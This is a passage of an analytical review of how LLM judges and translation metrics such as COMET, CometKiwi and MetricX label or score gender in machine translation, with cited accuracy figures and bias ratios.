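Piergentili and colleagues tell their judges to count plurals such as *los ciudadanos* ("the citizens") as masculine, as Derner and colleagues do. People can apply such a rule consistently. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) marked every gendered word in mGeNTE, a test set of European Parliament sentences with Italian, Spanish, German and Greek translations. Where the English gave no gender cue, most of the marked words were masculine forms used for people in general.

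A second annotator then repeated the work on 200 sentences per language. The two annotators' marks overlapped with a Dice coefficient between 0.92 and 0.95. This coefficient is twice the number of words that both people marked, divided by the total number of marks they made.

They were agreeing about the word, though, and readers may not picture a group of men. Di Natale and colleagues cite experiments in which masculine nouns made people think of men even when the writer meant everyone, but this effect was weaker for plurals than for singulars. *El ciudadano* is therefore stronger evidence of a man than *los ciudadanos* is of an all-male group. An auditor can label both as masculine but count the plurals separately.

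The rule also has to fit the language. German *die Teilnehmenden* ("the participants") covers men and women equally, while Italian writers have to choose between the masculine *i partecipanti* and the feminine *le partecipanti*.

### Neutral rewording

A translator can also avoid gender on purpose. French *le personnel médical* ("the medical staff") is grammatically masculine but doesn't indicate the gender of the people, so the right label is neutral. In Spanish, a teacher can be *docente* or *persona que enseña* ("person who teaches"). When three professional translators wrote neutral versions of the same 200 sentences for mGeNTE, their wording matched in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. No word list could cover that much variety, which is a good reason to try an LLM judge.

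Rewording can also cause the detection stage to miss a neutral translation. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues ask Claude for explicit occupation titles, and *persona que enseña* isn't really one, so it may drop out before the judge evaluates gender.

Piergentili and colleagues compared two ways of prompting a language model to recognise gender-neutral translations. With the direct prompt, the model reads the English and the translation and returns one verdict: neutral, correctly gendered or wrongly gendered. With the other prompt, it first lists every phrase that refers to people and labels each one as masculine, feminine or neutral, and as supported or unsupported by the English. It then gives the verdict. In one Spanish sentence, for example, GPT-4o marked *los ciudadanos* as masculine without support and *víctimas sacrificadas* ("sacrificed victims") as neutral, so its verdict was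 "wrongly gendered".

The team tested both prompts on mGeNTE's human translations, half of them gendered and half neutral. These are the accuracies for GPT-4o and the best open model:

| Judge and language | Direct verdict | Phrase labels first |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, Italian | 32.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o, German | 71.3% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o, Spanish | 67.2% | 80.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, Italian | 29.5% | 75.2% |
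| Qwen 2.5 72B, German | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, Spanish | 46.9% | 77.7% |

Much of the improvement came from neutral text. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o labelled only 11% of the neutral Italian translations as neutral and nearly all the others as gendered. With phrase labels, the share labelled neutral rose to 87%. The team couldn't check whether the phrase labels were correct, because mGeNTE has no gold labels for phrases.

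Even with the better prompt, GPT-4o had trouble with masculine defaults, where the English leaves the gender open but the translation makes it masculine. It labeled 96% of these Spanish translations as gendered, but only 59% as wrongly gendered. It treated the other gendered translations as though the English justified the gender. In Italian the figures were 90% and 52%, and in German the gap was much smaller. If an auditor already knows that the source is ambiguous, it seems safer to show the judge only the translation, as Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues do.

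### Neutral translations written by machines

Professional translators' neutral sentences are probably easier to judge than a machine's partly successful attempts, so Piergentili and colleagues also tested their judges on 1,080 Italian translations in which GPT-4 had tried to be neutral. Human experts had judged 740 of them neutral. Using phrase labels and the English source, GPT-4o recognised 95% of those, but its precision was 80%, which implies that it also accepted about half of the other 340.

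The gold labels count a partly neutral translation as gendered, so GPT-4o may often have labeled a translation neutral because it missed a single gendered word. With the direct prompt, it tended to make the opposite error, labeling neutral text as gendered. A small classifier trained for Italian did almost as well, with an F-score of 86.1% against GPT-4o's 86.9%.

Savoldi and colleagues adapted the phrase-first prompt and checked it on 1,000 translations (250 for each language) by five open models. Native speakers had labelled each translation as gendered or neutral.

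| Language | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o macro-F1 | Qwen 2.5 72B accuracy | Qwen 2.5 72B macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Spanish | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Italian | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Greek | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F-scores for the two labels, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Macro-F1 is lower than accuracy in every row, which suggests the judges were worse at the rarer label. That label is probably "neutral", since the five models often failed to write neutral translations, especially in Greek and Italian.

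These results are good for a difficult task, but they don't measure how often the judge confuses masculine with feminine, because both count as gendered. An occupation audit would need to test that separately.

LLMs and humans seem to agree less when they give scores instead of labels. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025), an LLM judge and a human evaluator scored English–Polish translations for inclusiveness. The LLM was stricter, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.52 with the human's.

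### New endings and pronouns

Some writers use forms meant to include everyone. In Italian they may end a word with a schwa, as in *lavoratorə* (worker), and in German they may put an asterisk before the feminine ending. "Not clear" is the closest of the audit's three labels, but using it records a deliberate choice as missing information. Hackenbuchner and colleagues have separate labels for inclusive forms and for pairs such as *el o la electricista*. Di Natale and colleagues label whole sentences as non-binary, binary-gendered (giving both forms), single-gendered or incoherent.

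Even experts disagree about which words are neutral. Di Natale and colleagues count *Schülerschaft* ("student body") as masculine because it contains *Schüler*, the masculine word for students. By the same rule, *Bürgerschaft* ("citizenry") would be masculine because it contains *Bürger*, but Piergentili and colleagues give it as an example of a neutral word in their German prompt. A judge could therefore follow one team's rule and still lose points on the other's test. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Di Natale and colleagues found no gain in accuracy when they used GPT-5.1 with reasoning instead of GPT-4.1 without it.

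Neopronouns are newly coined pronouns such as the English *xe*. When a text says that someone uses *xe*, the correct pronoun is clear, but it is not easy to measure whether a model uses it. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compares two automatic measures of misgendering, or referring to someone as the wrong gender. One measure puts different pronouns into a blank and checks which one the model gives the highest probability. The other lets the model continue the text and checks the first pronoun it writes.

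Across six models and three datasets, the two measures gave conflicting results for 20.2% of test cases, and for 24.2% of those with *xe*. An auditor's choice of method can therefore change the result. These figures aren't an LLM judge's error rate, since neither measure uses one.

Two of the researchers then read 2,400 of the models' continuations. They found that checking only the first pronoun had missed mistakes later in the text and had counted some pronouns that referred to somebody else. Models also avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or job, and they added gendered words such as "girl", so a pronoun count captures only part of what a reader sees. Both researchers labelled 200 of the continuations and agreed about the pronouns 96% of the time, so people can evidently agree on this task when the text states the pronouns.

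### Names as the only cue

After reading "Elizabeth's pronouns are he/him/his", some of those models called Elizabeth a girl. Stated pronouns should override what a name suggests, so a judge should label Elizabeth masculine. Subramonian and colleagues are more cautious about the word "girl", because whether a gendered word misgenders a real person depends on that person and the context.

If the name is the only cue, the right label depends on the audit's rule. Piergentili and colleagues tell their judges to ignore names in the English source. If the source is "Maria is a teacher" and the Spanish has *maestra*, judges following this rule would label the translation as wrongly gendered, which many readers would find odd. But Derner and colleagues count first names as masculine or feminine words.

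Both choices make sense. A name doesn't determine anyone's identity, but most readers will infer a gender from "Maria". A less strongly gendered name is like the weak cue in the Bayes example. An auditor who writes the source texts can leave names out. For text the auditor didn't write, it would help to mark the labels that rest only on a name, so readers can see the result with and without them.

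### Conflicting markers

*Reinigungskraft*, a German word for a cleaner of any gender, is grammatically feminine and takes the article *die*. Hackenbuchner and colleagues labelled it neutral when the grammar was correct. When a system wrote *der fleißige Reinigungskraft* ("the hard-working cleaner"), with a masculine article, they labelled it an error. Someone else might label that phrase masculine, because *der* could make a reader think of a man.

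GPT-4o could also answer "error" but seldom did, which probably explains why its agreement with people varied so much between translation systems. Across Greek, German and Spanish, its kappa averaged 0.78 for DeepL's translations but 0.35 for those of EuroLLM, which made the most errors. Some of the apparent difference in bias between the two systems could therefore come from GPT-4o's trouble with bad grammar.

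In the audit by Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, "not clear" would be the best of the three labels for contradictory grammar.

### When people are unsure too

Gold labels for gender can be uncertain in pictures as well as in text. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) used five image generators to make about 500 pictures of CEOs, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. At least two people labelled each picture female or male, with a kappa of 0.82. If half the pictures showed women, this kappa would mean the labellers agreed on about 91% of them.

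The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, so every picture has a single label. But a judge tested against those labels could be marked wrong on the same pictures that had divided the annotators. Because the people in the pictures don't exist, the labels can be checked only against their appearance and not their identity. Keeping each annotator's first answer would let a researcher report the judge's accuracy separately for the pictures they disagreed on, and the same would work for translations.

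### What a "not clear" label does

Without a "not clear" option, a judge would have to label every *l'architecte* as a man or a woman, but a model given the option can overuse it. *FairTranslate* (2025) reports a similar problem in English–French translation. When the prompt mentioned neutral forms, the models tended to make every sentence neutral, so the team added an instruction to use the ordinary masculine or feminine when a neutral form was not called for. A judge might do the same, so its test should include plenty of clearly gendered sentences as well as ambiguous ones.

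In an audit with only three labels, "not clear" can cover a noun with the same form for both genders, a careful neutral rewording, a grammatical contradiction or a judge's failure to decide. GRAPE excludes all of these cases, so a system gets no credit for writing the neutral *docente* instead of the masculine *profesor*. Savoldi and colleagues found that their five models usually recognised when the English text did not specify gender, but differed widely in how often they then wrote a neutral translation.

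The dropped cases aren't spread evenly across languages, either. In Hackenbuchner and colleagues' main test, human labelers marked 60% to 75% of the Dutch translations as neutral, depending on the system, but almost none in the other three languages. If neutral translations were dropped, a Dutch bias score would describe a minority of the translations and a Greek score nearly all of them. The remaining cases may also be easier, as they were in Lee and colleagues' test of term matching.

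The judge has already produced the "not clear" labels, so an auditor can report their share for each system and occupation without further labeling. The judge could also give a short reason for each label, such as "one-form noun" or "conflicting article", which a speaker of the language could check against the sentence.

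## Is COMET a precedent for using language models as judges?

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also defend their judge by pointing out that many of the best metrics for translation quality, such as COMET, are based on large language models. They take this common practice as support for using such models to evaluate "translation quality and related properties", which presumably include the gender of a job title.

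COMET contains a language model, and translation researchers rely on it. Whether that is a reason to trust Claude's gender labels depends on how COMET works and why researchers trust it.

### How COMET scores a translation

Older metrics score a translation by its overlap with a reference, a human translation of the same text. BLEU, the best known of these, counts matching words and short sequences of words. Suppose the reference is "The doctor phoned the patient yesterday" and a system writes "Yesterday the physician called the patient". The meaning is the same, but only four of the six words and one of the five two-word sequences ("the patient") match, so the BLEU score is low.

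Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, compare meanings instead. Their metric takes the source text, the system's translation and a reference. XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that learned from text in many languages by filling in hidden words, produces a vector for each word or piece of a word at each of its layers. COMET takes a weighted average across the layers and a plain average across the words. This leaves one vector per text: *s* for the source, *h* for the system's translation and *r* for the reference. It then joins six pieces into one long vector:

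*x* = [*h*; *r*; *h* ⊙ *s*; *h* ⊙ *r*; |*h* − *s*|; |*h* − *r*|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and |*h* − *s*| is the size of the difference at each entry. If the translation and the source mean the same thing, those differences should be small. A small neural network then turns *x* into a single score.

Rei and colleagues trained the network to predict human ratings, and then trained the language model along with it. One version learned from 12,000 translated customer-support messages in which trained annotators had marked the errors. A major error counted five times as much as a minor one, and a critical error ten times as much. Another version learned from 173,000 translations to predict how much editing each one needed. A third learned from pairs of translations that people had ranked. This version has no final network and scores a translation by its distance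 from the source and the reference.

The version of COMET trained on rankings ordered pairs of English–German translations from 2019 the same way people did 71% of the time, compared with 62% for BLEU (calculated from the reported correlations of 0.427 and 0.248). COMET was clearly better, but it still ranked more than a quarter of the pairs differently from people.

### From trained metrics to prompted models

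COMET differs from an LLM judge in almost every way that matters here. It was trained on thousands of human ratings to produce one number. It doesn't write text or follow instructions, so it can't be asked whether *l'architecte* is a man. Claude labels gender by following a prompt, and it could do a different task if given a different prompt.

Later metrics gradually became more like language-model judges. CometKiwi works much like COMET but needs no reference translation, which makes it a quality estimation (QE) metric. xCOMET also detects individual errors. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues built MetricX-25, the 2025 version of Google's MetricX, by further training Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model, on public human ratings (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*). The claim that leading metrics rest on large language models is therefore true of MetricX-25 but only loosely describes the original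 COMET. All of these metrics were still trained for their one task on human ratings.

GEMBA is a closer precedent than COMET. Introduced by Kocmi and Federmann in 2023, it prompts a generative model to score a translation. In a variant called GEMBA-MQM, the model lists the errors and how serious they are, and a program adds them up. Neither requires training a model on ratings. Researchers treat these methods as a separate kind of metric. For example, *FiRE* (2026) classifies xCOMET and CometKiwi as regression-based evaluators and GEMBA-MQM as an LLM judge.

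### Why researchers trust these metrics

Translation researchers accept a metric largely because it performs well at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Every year the organisers collect human ratings of new translations and check how well the competing metrics agree with them. The test has to be repeated because no metric is "uniformly reliable", according to *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (2026), particularly when the systems being compared are close in quality.

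Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 metrics across 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. For most pairs, people marked the errors in each translation and then moved a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). The organisers asked how often a metric put two systems in the same order as people did, and how often it agreed with people about two translations of the same passage. The second comparison allows ties, so guessing would score below 50%. These are averages for the 14 language pairs with references:

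| Metric | Type | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single passages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 84.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude 4 | Prompted | 83.9% | 35.2% |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted | 81.5% | 53.3% |
| chrF | Character overlap | 78.3% | 55.4% |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 76.7% | 54.3% |
| MetricX-25 | Trained | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 70.1% | 53.9% |
| CometKiwi-22 | Trained, no reference | 51.5% | 48.4% |
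| Mistral 7B | Prompted | 50.7% | 27.4% |

The prompted models were best at ranking systems, but simple overlap metrics beat them on single passages. COMET-22, an updated COMET, did worse than BLEU on both tasks. The organisers call the strength of the overlap metrics surprising and suggest that the harder texts, longer passages and wider range of languages may have contributed.

Developers had also built some translation systems to score well on metrics like COMET, and a metric's past accuracy is a poor guide once developers start optimising for it. To examine this problem, the organisers used a narrower selection of systems. On a measure very similar to the one for systems in the table, COMET-22 then rose from 0.71 to 0.77, level with BLEU, whose score hardly changed.

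Prompted models did much better in 2026. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces that year's official results for eight language directions. Each result is the average of a score for ranking systems and a score for single passages. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 0.830 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 0.828, both without a reference. COMET-22, which had the reference, got 0.736, slightly below chrF at 0.746. The largest xCOMET model got 0.681 and CometKiwi-22 got 0.575. Gemini also beat COMET-22 on single passages alone, 0.736 to 0.610.

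The organisers changed both the rating method and the measure for single passages in 2026, so the two years' figures aren't directly comparable. COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 are also old. Even so, prompted models like the audit's judge now provide the best evidence that language models can judge translations, and COMET is a weaker example.

### What the precedent supports

This history shows that a language model can be trusted to evaluate another language model's output in at least some cases, which answers one objection to the audit. Ratings from models of this kind have repeatedly agreed with people's ratings of translation quality, and in 2026 the best of these models achieved this without a human translation to compare against.

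But that trust depends on the tests, and a good result applies only to the model, prompt and task tested. Lavie and colleagues gave 12 models the same prompt, and the models' agreement with people when comparing translation systems ranged from 84.9% for GPT-4.1 to 50.7%, about chance, for Mistral 7B. *TQLite* (2026) reports a similar problem with the GEMBA-MQM prompt on 2022 data. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4 on individual Chinese–English translations but lagged behind other models at ranking systems, and the Qwen 3 models did poorly.

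Changing the prompt can matter just as much. GPT-4o's accuracy on Italian more than doubled when Piergentili and colleagues had it label phrases first. If a new prompt can change the same model's accuracy that much on the same translations, a model's success at scoring translation quality is weak evidence of how well it labels gender.

The tasks also require attention to different things. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) points out that learned metrics are trained on routine translation quality and give one score per passage, and that none was designed to pick out a few decisive places in a long, fluent text. Gender often depends on one of these places, like the single letter that separates *le* from *la*. A metric can predict the overall rating of a 100-word passage quite well while almost ignoring that letter.

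### Rankings and levels

WMT's 2025 measures depend only on the order of the scores, so a metric that scored every translation five points lower would get the same result. That's reasonable for a metric whose main use is to find the better of two systems.

The audit's main result is the share of translations that are masculine. Suppose a judge mislabels a tenth of feminine forms as masculine, whichever system wrote them. The systems will stay in the same order, so a WMT-style test of rankings would not reveal the error, but the audit will overstate the masculine share for every system. Finding the error requires comparing the judge's labels with human labels one by one.

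### Agreement on average and fairness between groups

A metric can also agree well with people overall and still treat men and women differently. Suppose people have compared 1,000 pairs of translations, and in 20 of those pairs the important difference is that one translation turns a woman into a man. A metric that always scored the masculine version higher would get all 20 wrong, but this would lower its accuracy by only two percentage points.

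Human raters may have the same bias. If they mark down *la plombière* because the word sounds odd to them, a metric trained on their ratings will probably do the same. The bias would then improve the metric's score when it is evaluated against human ratings.

Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, found that most of the QE metrics they tested favour masculine translations when the source leaves gender open. They note that researchers have tuned such metrics to match human judgement while largely overlooking social bias. The metrics cited as a precedent for using language models as judges therefore show the same kind of bias that critics suspect in those judges.

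Metrics can also be biased between languages, as *XQ-MEval* (2026) found when it tested nine of them on translations of controlled quality. A metric can be useful within each language and still score one language's translations lower than equally good translations in another.

### Better precedents and a better test

Elsewhere in their paper, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues cite closer precedents, the LLM judges that Derner's and Piergentili's teams used to study gender. Those judges label gender, whereas COMET scores quality, and both teams compared the judges' labels with human labels. The results were mixed, but they show where such judges make mistakes, which COMET's record can't show.

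The team's own accuracy test matters more than any precedent. If that test is good enough, the audit doesn't need COMET as a precedent. COMET's success at predicting quality ratings also doesn't make up for limited testing, as in the case of *l'architecte*.

A gender judge should in one respect be easier to validate than a quality metric, because people agree much more about gender. Zheng and colleagues had ten professional annotators score three translations of each of 217 texts. On average, an annotator's preference between two translations matched the final expert-revised scores in only 54.7% of pairs. The team's LLM judge matched those scores in 59.9% of pairs, which was better than seven of the ten annotators but still left a lot of disagreement. Native speakers checking gender labels for Stanovsky and colleagues agreed with each other 90% of the time, even on the output of 2019 translation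 systems. Auditors can therefore set a much higher standard for a gender judge.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, show how a small team can choose a judge by testing it. For their WMT entry, they tried various prompts and models on translations that people had already rated, and dropped any prompt that did no better than CometKiwi and xCOMET. They mainly measured how well a judge's scores separated good translations from bad ones. They set aside about 30% of the data for testing and chose the cheapest and fastest of the options that performed similarly. They acknowledge that they tested only two language pairs with real human ratings, while the competition included new languages and a new rating method. An auditor could follow the same procedure with gender labels, with the advantage of testing on the languages and systems in the audit.

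WMT's "sentinel" metrics would also be worth copying. The organisers deliberately withhold information these metrics should need, to check whether the test is too easy. One scores translations without using the source text, so it can't measure whether they are faithful. In 2025 its rankings still matched human rankings on 57.3% of system pairs, more than CometKiwi's did.

The equivalent for gender is a program that always answers "masculine". Claude labeled about 96% of Google Translate's gendered French translations in the audit as masculine, so by those labels the program would be about 96% accurate on these translations, but its recall on the feminine forms would be zero.

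## Are translation metrics such as COMET themselves gender-biased?

Most translation metrics tested so far score a masculine translation slightly higher than a feminine one when the source fits both equally well. The evidence comes mainly from quality estimation (QE) metrics such as CometKiwi, which need no reference translation. The original COMET is harder to test this way because its reference is usually gendered, which raises the score of a translation with the same gender.

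### Two translations that differ only in gender

Zaranis and colleagues tested 11 QE metrics on pairs of human translations that differ only in the words that mark gender, such as *el doctor* and *la doctora*. Any difference in score must therefore come from those words. Seven metrics were trained on human ratings and belong to the CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX families. The other four are general language models, including GPT-4o, given a short GEMBA prompt to score each translation from 0 to 100.

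In the first test, the English doesn't indicate gender. The team divided the feminine translation's score by the masculine one's, so a ratio below 1 means that the masculine translation scored higher. The ratio was significantly below 1 for every metric in all eight target languages, except for the MetricX models in German.

The gaps are small. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test in *FairQE* and found that CometKiwi 22's ratio of feminine to masculine scores ranged from 0.978 in French to 0.994 in German. At a ratio of 0.98, if the masculine translation scores 0.85, the feminine one scores about 0.83. Larger models aren't necessarily less biased. Zaranis and colleagues found that the masculine preference grew with model size within the CometKiwi family, and Jang and colleagues' French ratio for a larger CometKiwi was only 0.903.

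All the metrics except MetricX and Mistral 7B also scored gender-neutral translations significantly lower than gendered ones, even though the English did not specify a gender. This comparison is harder to interpret than the first because neutral translations often reword the sentence, and the rewording itself may affect the score.

### When the text does give the gender

A preference between two correct translations is one kind of bias. It is worse for a metric to prefer a wrong translation, so Zaranis and colleagues also used sentences in which a word such as "her" or "his" settles the matter. The metric makes an error if it fails to give the correct translation the higher score, which means that a tie counts as an error. The team then compared the two genders:

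ratio = (error rate when the person is a woman) / (error rate when the person is a man)

In a harder version, only the preceding sentence reveals the gender. Most metrics score one sentence at a time, so the team attached the preceding sentence to both the source and the translation. For the trained metrics, the team tried both leaving the attached sentence in English and machine-translating it. The right-hand columns below show their scores with the machine-translated sentence. The two prompted models, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, received the attached sentence in English.

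| Metric | Errors, gender in the sentence | Ratio | Errors for men, gender in context | Errors for women, gender in context | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 10% | 28% | 6.68 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 8% | 19% | 4.85 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 | 9% | 37% | 7.03 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 24% | 32% | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | 24% | 61% | 2.64 |
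| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 | 79% | 96% | 1.22 |

The 6.68 for CometKiwi 22 is the average of separate ratios for eight languages, which is why it is much higher than the 2.8 you get by dividing 28% by 10%. Averaging ratios gives a lot of weight to languages where the metric makes few errors about men. Suppose a metric gets 20% of women and 2% of men wrong in one language, and 20% of both in another. The ratios are 10 and 1, with an average of 5.5, but across both languages together the metric makes only 1.8 times as many errors about women. CometKiwi 22's ratio was 10.8 in Russian, 1.5 in Hindi and 0.8 in Arabic, where it made more errors about men. "Nearly seven times as many errors about women" is therefore a poor summary, although the bias is large in six of the eight languages.

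Translating the context made CometKiwi 22 more accurate but also more biased. With the context in English, its error rate was 32% for men and 25% for women. With the context translated, the rate fell to 10% for men but rose slightly to 28% for women. The total error rate fell from 28% to 19%, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have missed the increase in bias.

One plausible reason is that the metric ignores the context. The sentence is ambiguous without it, so a metric that keeps its usual masculine preference will be right about every man and wrong about every woman. Another is that the machine translation of the context made some of the women masculine. Zaranis and colleagues suspect that the translated context biases the metrics towards masculine forms, and they saw similar trends with Google Translate. The 6.68 may therefore include some of the translation system's bias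 as well as the metric's.

Most of GPT-4o's errors were ties. It tended to give round scores such as 90 or 95, and in the context test it gave both translations the same score 38% of the time. Since its total error rate was 44%, it scored the wrong gender higher in only about 6% of cases. Those cases are too few to explain the gap between the error rates of 24% for men and 61% for women, so ties must have been much more common when the context called for a feminine form.

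A metric with little apparent bias isn't necessarily fair. Mistral 7B's average ratio on ambiguous sources was 0.996, almost exact parity, but it failed to recognise the right gender in 74% of the sentences that state it. It seems to treat men and women alike mainly because it doesn't distinguish between them. Of the metrics closest to parity on ambiguous sources, only MetricX 23 XL could also reliably tell the genders apart.

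Human translations are cleaner than the translations metrics usually score, so the team repeated the in-sentence test on Google Translate's output. They kept only pairs in which both translations had the right gender and similar quality. All seven trained metrics had average ratios above 1, from 1.17 to 1.96, including CometKiwi 23 XXL, the one exception in the earlier test, which rose from 0.87 to 1.62. I would not read much into that reversal on its own, because French and Arabic, with ratios of 4 and 3, account for most of it, and with about 150 pairs per language there are very few errors to compare.

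### What a small preference does in practice

Developers use QE metrics to select training data by scoring millions of translated sentences from the web and discarding those below a threshold. Many translations score close to that threshold, so a small difference in score can determine which ones are kept. With CometKiwi 23 XXL and a threshold of 0.8, Zaranis and colleagues found that 75% of the masculine Italian translations passed but only 63% of the feminine ones, although both were equally correct. A collection that was evenly split before filtering would end up about 54% masculine, and a translation system trained on it would have fewer feminine examples to learn from.

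WMT (2026) added a task that resembles this filter, in which a system decides whether a translation is free of errors and can be published without further checks. If such a system has the same masculine preference, correct feminine translations will go to a human editor more often than correct masculine ones.

Metrics can also be used to choose among candidate translations. Zaranis and colleagues generated 50 translations of each ambiguous sentence in six languages with TowerInstruct, then used CometKiwi to select the best. They measured the skew by subtracting the number of matches with the masculine wording from the number with the feminine wording. The skew was −45.7 without a metric, −46.8 with CometKiwi 22 and −43.5 with CometKiwi 23 XXL.

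The first change, which the team describes as amplifying the bias, is only about one point, and nearly all of the skew was there before the metric was applied. The second change is odd because CometKiwi 23 XXL made the output slightly less masculine even though it had the stronger masculine preference on ambiguous pairs. A metric's preference between two otherwise identical sentences evidently doesn't predict which it will select from 50 different ones.

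A biased metric could also distort a bias study that relies on it. *FairTranslate* used COMET and the word-matching metric BLEU to compare translations about men, women and people described with inclusive forms. Every model scored highest on the male texts and lowest on the inclusive ones. If the study had used only COMET, the gap could have come from either the translations or the metric. BLEU isn't trained on data that could give it a gender bias, so finding the same gap with BLEU makes a real difference between the translations more likely.

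### Plumbers, midwives and 33 language pairs

Filandrianos and Menis Mastromichalakis, two of the researchers who cited COMET as a precedent, were also among the researchers on the second large study. Its test set, GAMBIT+, extends the audit's English texts to 33 language pairs by combining three source languages (English, Turkish and Finnish) with eleven target languages that have grammatical gender.

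Filandrianos and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate each text with the occupation in one gender. In a new conversation, Claude then changed only the occupation's gender. Some pairs were identical because the target language didn't mark the difference. The team dropped a text from all languages if its pair was identical in any of them, which left 8,771 of the original 9,805 texts.

A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then checked a tenth of the pairs for any difference other than gender. The share that passed ranged from 86.75% in Icelandic to 98.38% in Portuguese. The team read about 100 of the pairs that failed and found most were fine. Claude had typically flagged an adjective or article that had to change along with the noun.

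The pass rates therefore probably understate how well the pairs match. But Claude wasn't asked whether both versions sound natural. The Icelandic example about the professor uses the same noun in both versions and puts the equivalent of "Mr" or "Mrs" in front of it. If a metric gives a lower score to an awkward or invented feminine form, the cause may be the wording rather than the gender.

Teams competing at WMT 2025 ran their metrics on the pairs, and the organisers ran a few baseline metrics for comparison. All ten metrics in the analysis gave significantly different scores to the masculine and feminine versions, in every language. With thousands of pairs per language, even a tiny difference would be significant, so the sizes matter more. The team divided each metric's average difference by the range of its scores, to make metrics with different scales comparable:

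normalised difference = |masculine score − feminine score| / (highest score − lowest score) × 100%

| Metric | Average difference | Stated range of scores | Normalised difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UvA-MT | 0.1314 | 0.126 | 104.29% |
| rankedCOMET | 0.0455 | 0.064 | 71.09% |
| MetricX-25 | 0.6151 | 8.260 | 7.45% |
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.0100 | 0.242 | 4.13% |
| Polyic-3 | 0.6197 | 19.985 | 3.10% |

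The first row is impossible as described, because the average difference between scores can't exceed their range. Perhaps the team took the range from averages instead of single scores, which would make it too narrow. In that case all the percentages are too high, and by different amounts, so we can't use them to rank the metrics. The raw difference for CometKiwi 22 is easier to interpret. It is one point on a scale from 0 to 100, about what we would expect from the ratios in the other two studies.

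UvA-MT also seems to explain a result that puzzled the team. For seven target languages, the average difference was about nine percentage points higher with English as the source than with Finnish, but for Greek, Spanish, French and Portuguese there was hardly any gap. The team suggests that English carries stronger gender associations. But UvA-MT scored only translations from English, and adding one metric at 104% to nine that average about 13% raises the mean by roughly nine points, the size of the gap. The other four languages also fit this explanation if their averages left out UvA-MT's scores, although the team says that UvA-MT covered every target language.

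The results for individual jobs are more reliable, because a badly chosen range doesn't change which version a metric scores higher. Scores favored the masculine version most strongly for jobs such as ships' engineers, plumbers and vehicle mechanics, and the feminine version most strongly for fashion models, child care workers and midwives. The masculine preferences were larger, and the tenth job on the list of strongest feminine preferences was already close to even, so few occupations can have leaned clearly feminine. CometKiwi 22 scored the masculine version higher even for secretaries and receptionists, which are both on that list.

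These metrics show much the same pattern as the translation systems, a masculine default with a few stereotypically female exceptions. Using such a metric to improve a translator would do little to remove the bias.

The metrics also tended to show larger score differences when more words in a text change with gender. The correlation was weak for most metrics, at about 0.2 or less, but it suggests that a long feminine text may score slightly lower for each feminine article and adjective, as well as for the job title.

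### Trying to correct the scores

Jang and colleagues propose a method that leaves the metric as it is and adjusts its scores. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, finds the gendered words in a translation and writes versions in the other genders. The metric scores all the versions. When the source is ambiguous, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is the estimated bias. When the source gives the gender, the bias is the amount by which a wrong version beats a right one. GPT-4.1 mini then gives its own score, with instructions to treat valid versions alike, and a formula mixes the two:

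*B* = 5 × (bias on ambiguous words) + 5 × (bias on words with a stated gender)

*w* = *B* / (1 + *B*)

final score = *w* × (language model's score) + (1 − *w*) × (metric's score)

Suppose the source is ambiguous about gender, and a metric gives a feminine translation 0.78 and its masculine version 0.82. The bias is 0.04, so *B* is 0.2 and *w* is one sixth. If the language model gives the feminine translation 0.84, the translation's final score is 0.79. When the metric shows no bias, *w* is zero and the metric's score is unchanged.

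The method moved CometKiwi 22's ratio closer to 1 in all six languages tested, for example from 0.983 to 0.995 in Spanish. In Hindi, the metric's accuracy on sentences that state the gender rose from 55.3% to 74.0%. Its agreement with human quality ratings for English–German also improved. Neutral translations still scored lower than gendered ones in all three languages where the team compared them.

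The reason the method works is less clear. In Spanish, the language model's own scores had a ratio of 0.981, slightly more masculine than CometKiwi's 0.983, but the mixture reached 0.995. So the correction can't simply come from adding less biased scores. Jang and colleagues note that the language model tends to give higher scores than the metric, and that giving it too much weight can skew the result towards the feminine. Some of the improvement may come from one distortion offsetting another, which might not happen with a different metric or language model. The team used only GPT-4.1 mini, on datasets chosen for their gendered content.

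### From scoring to labelling

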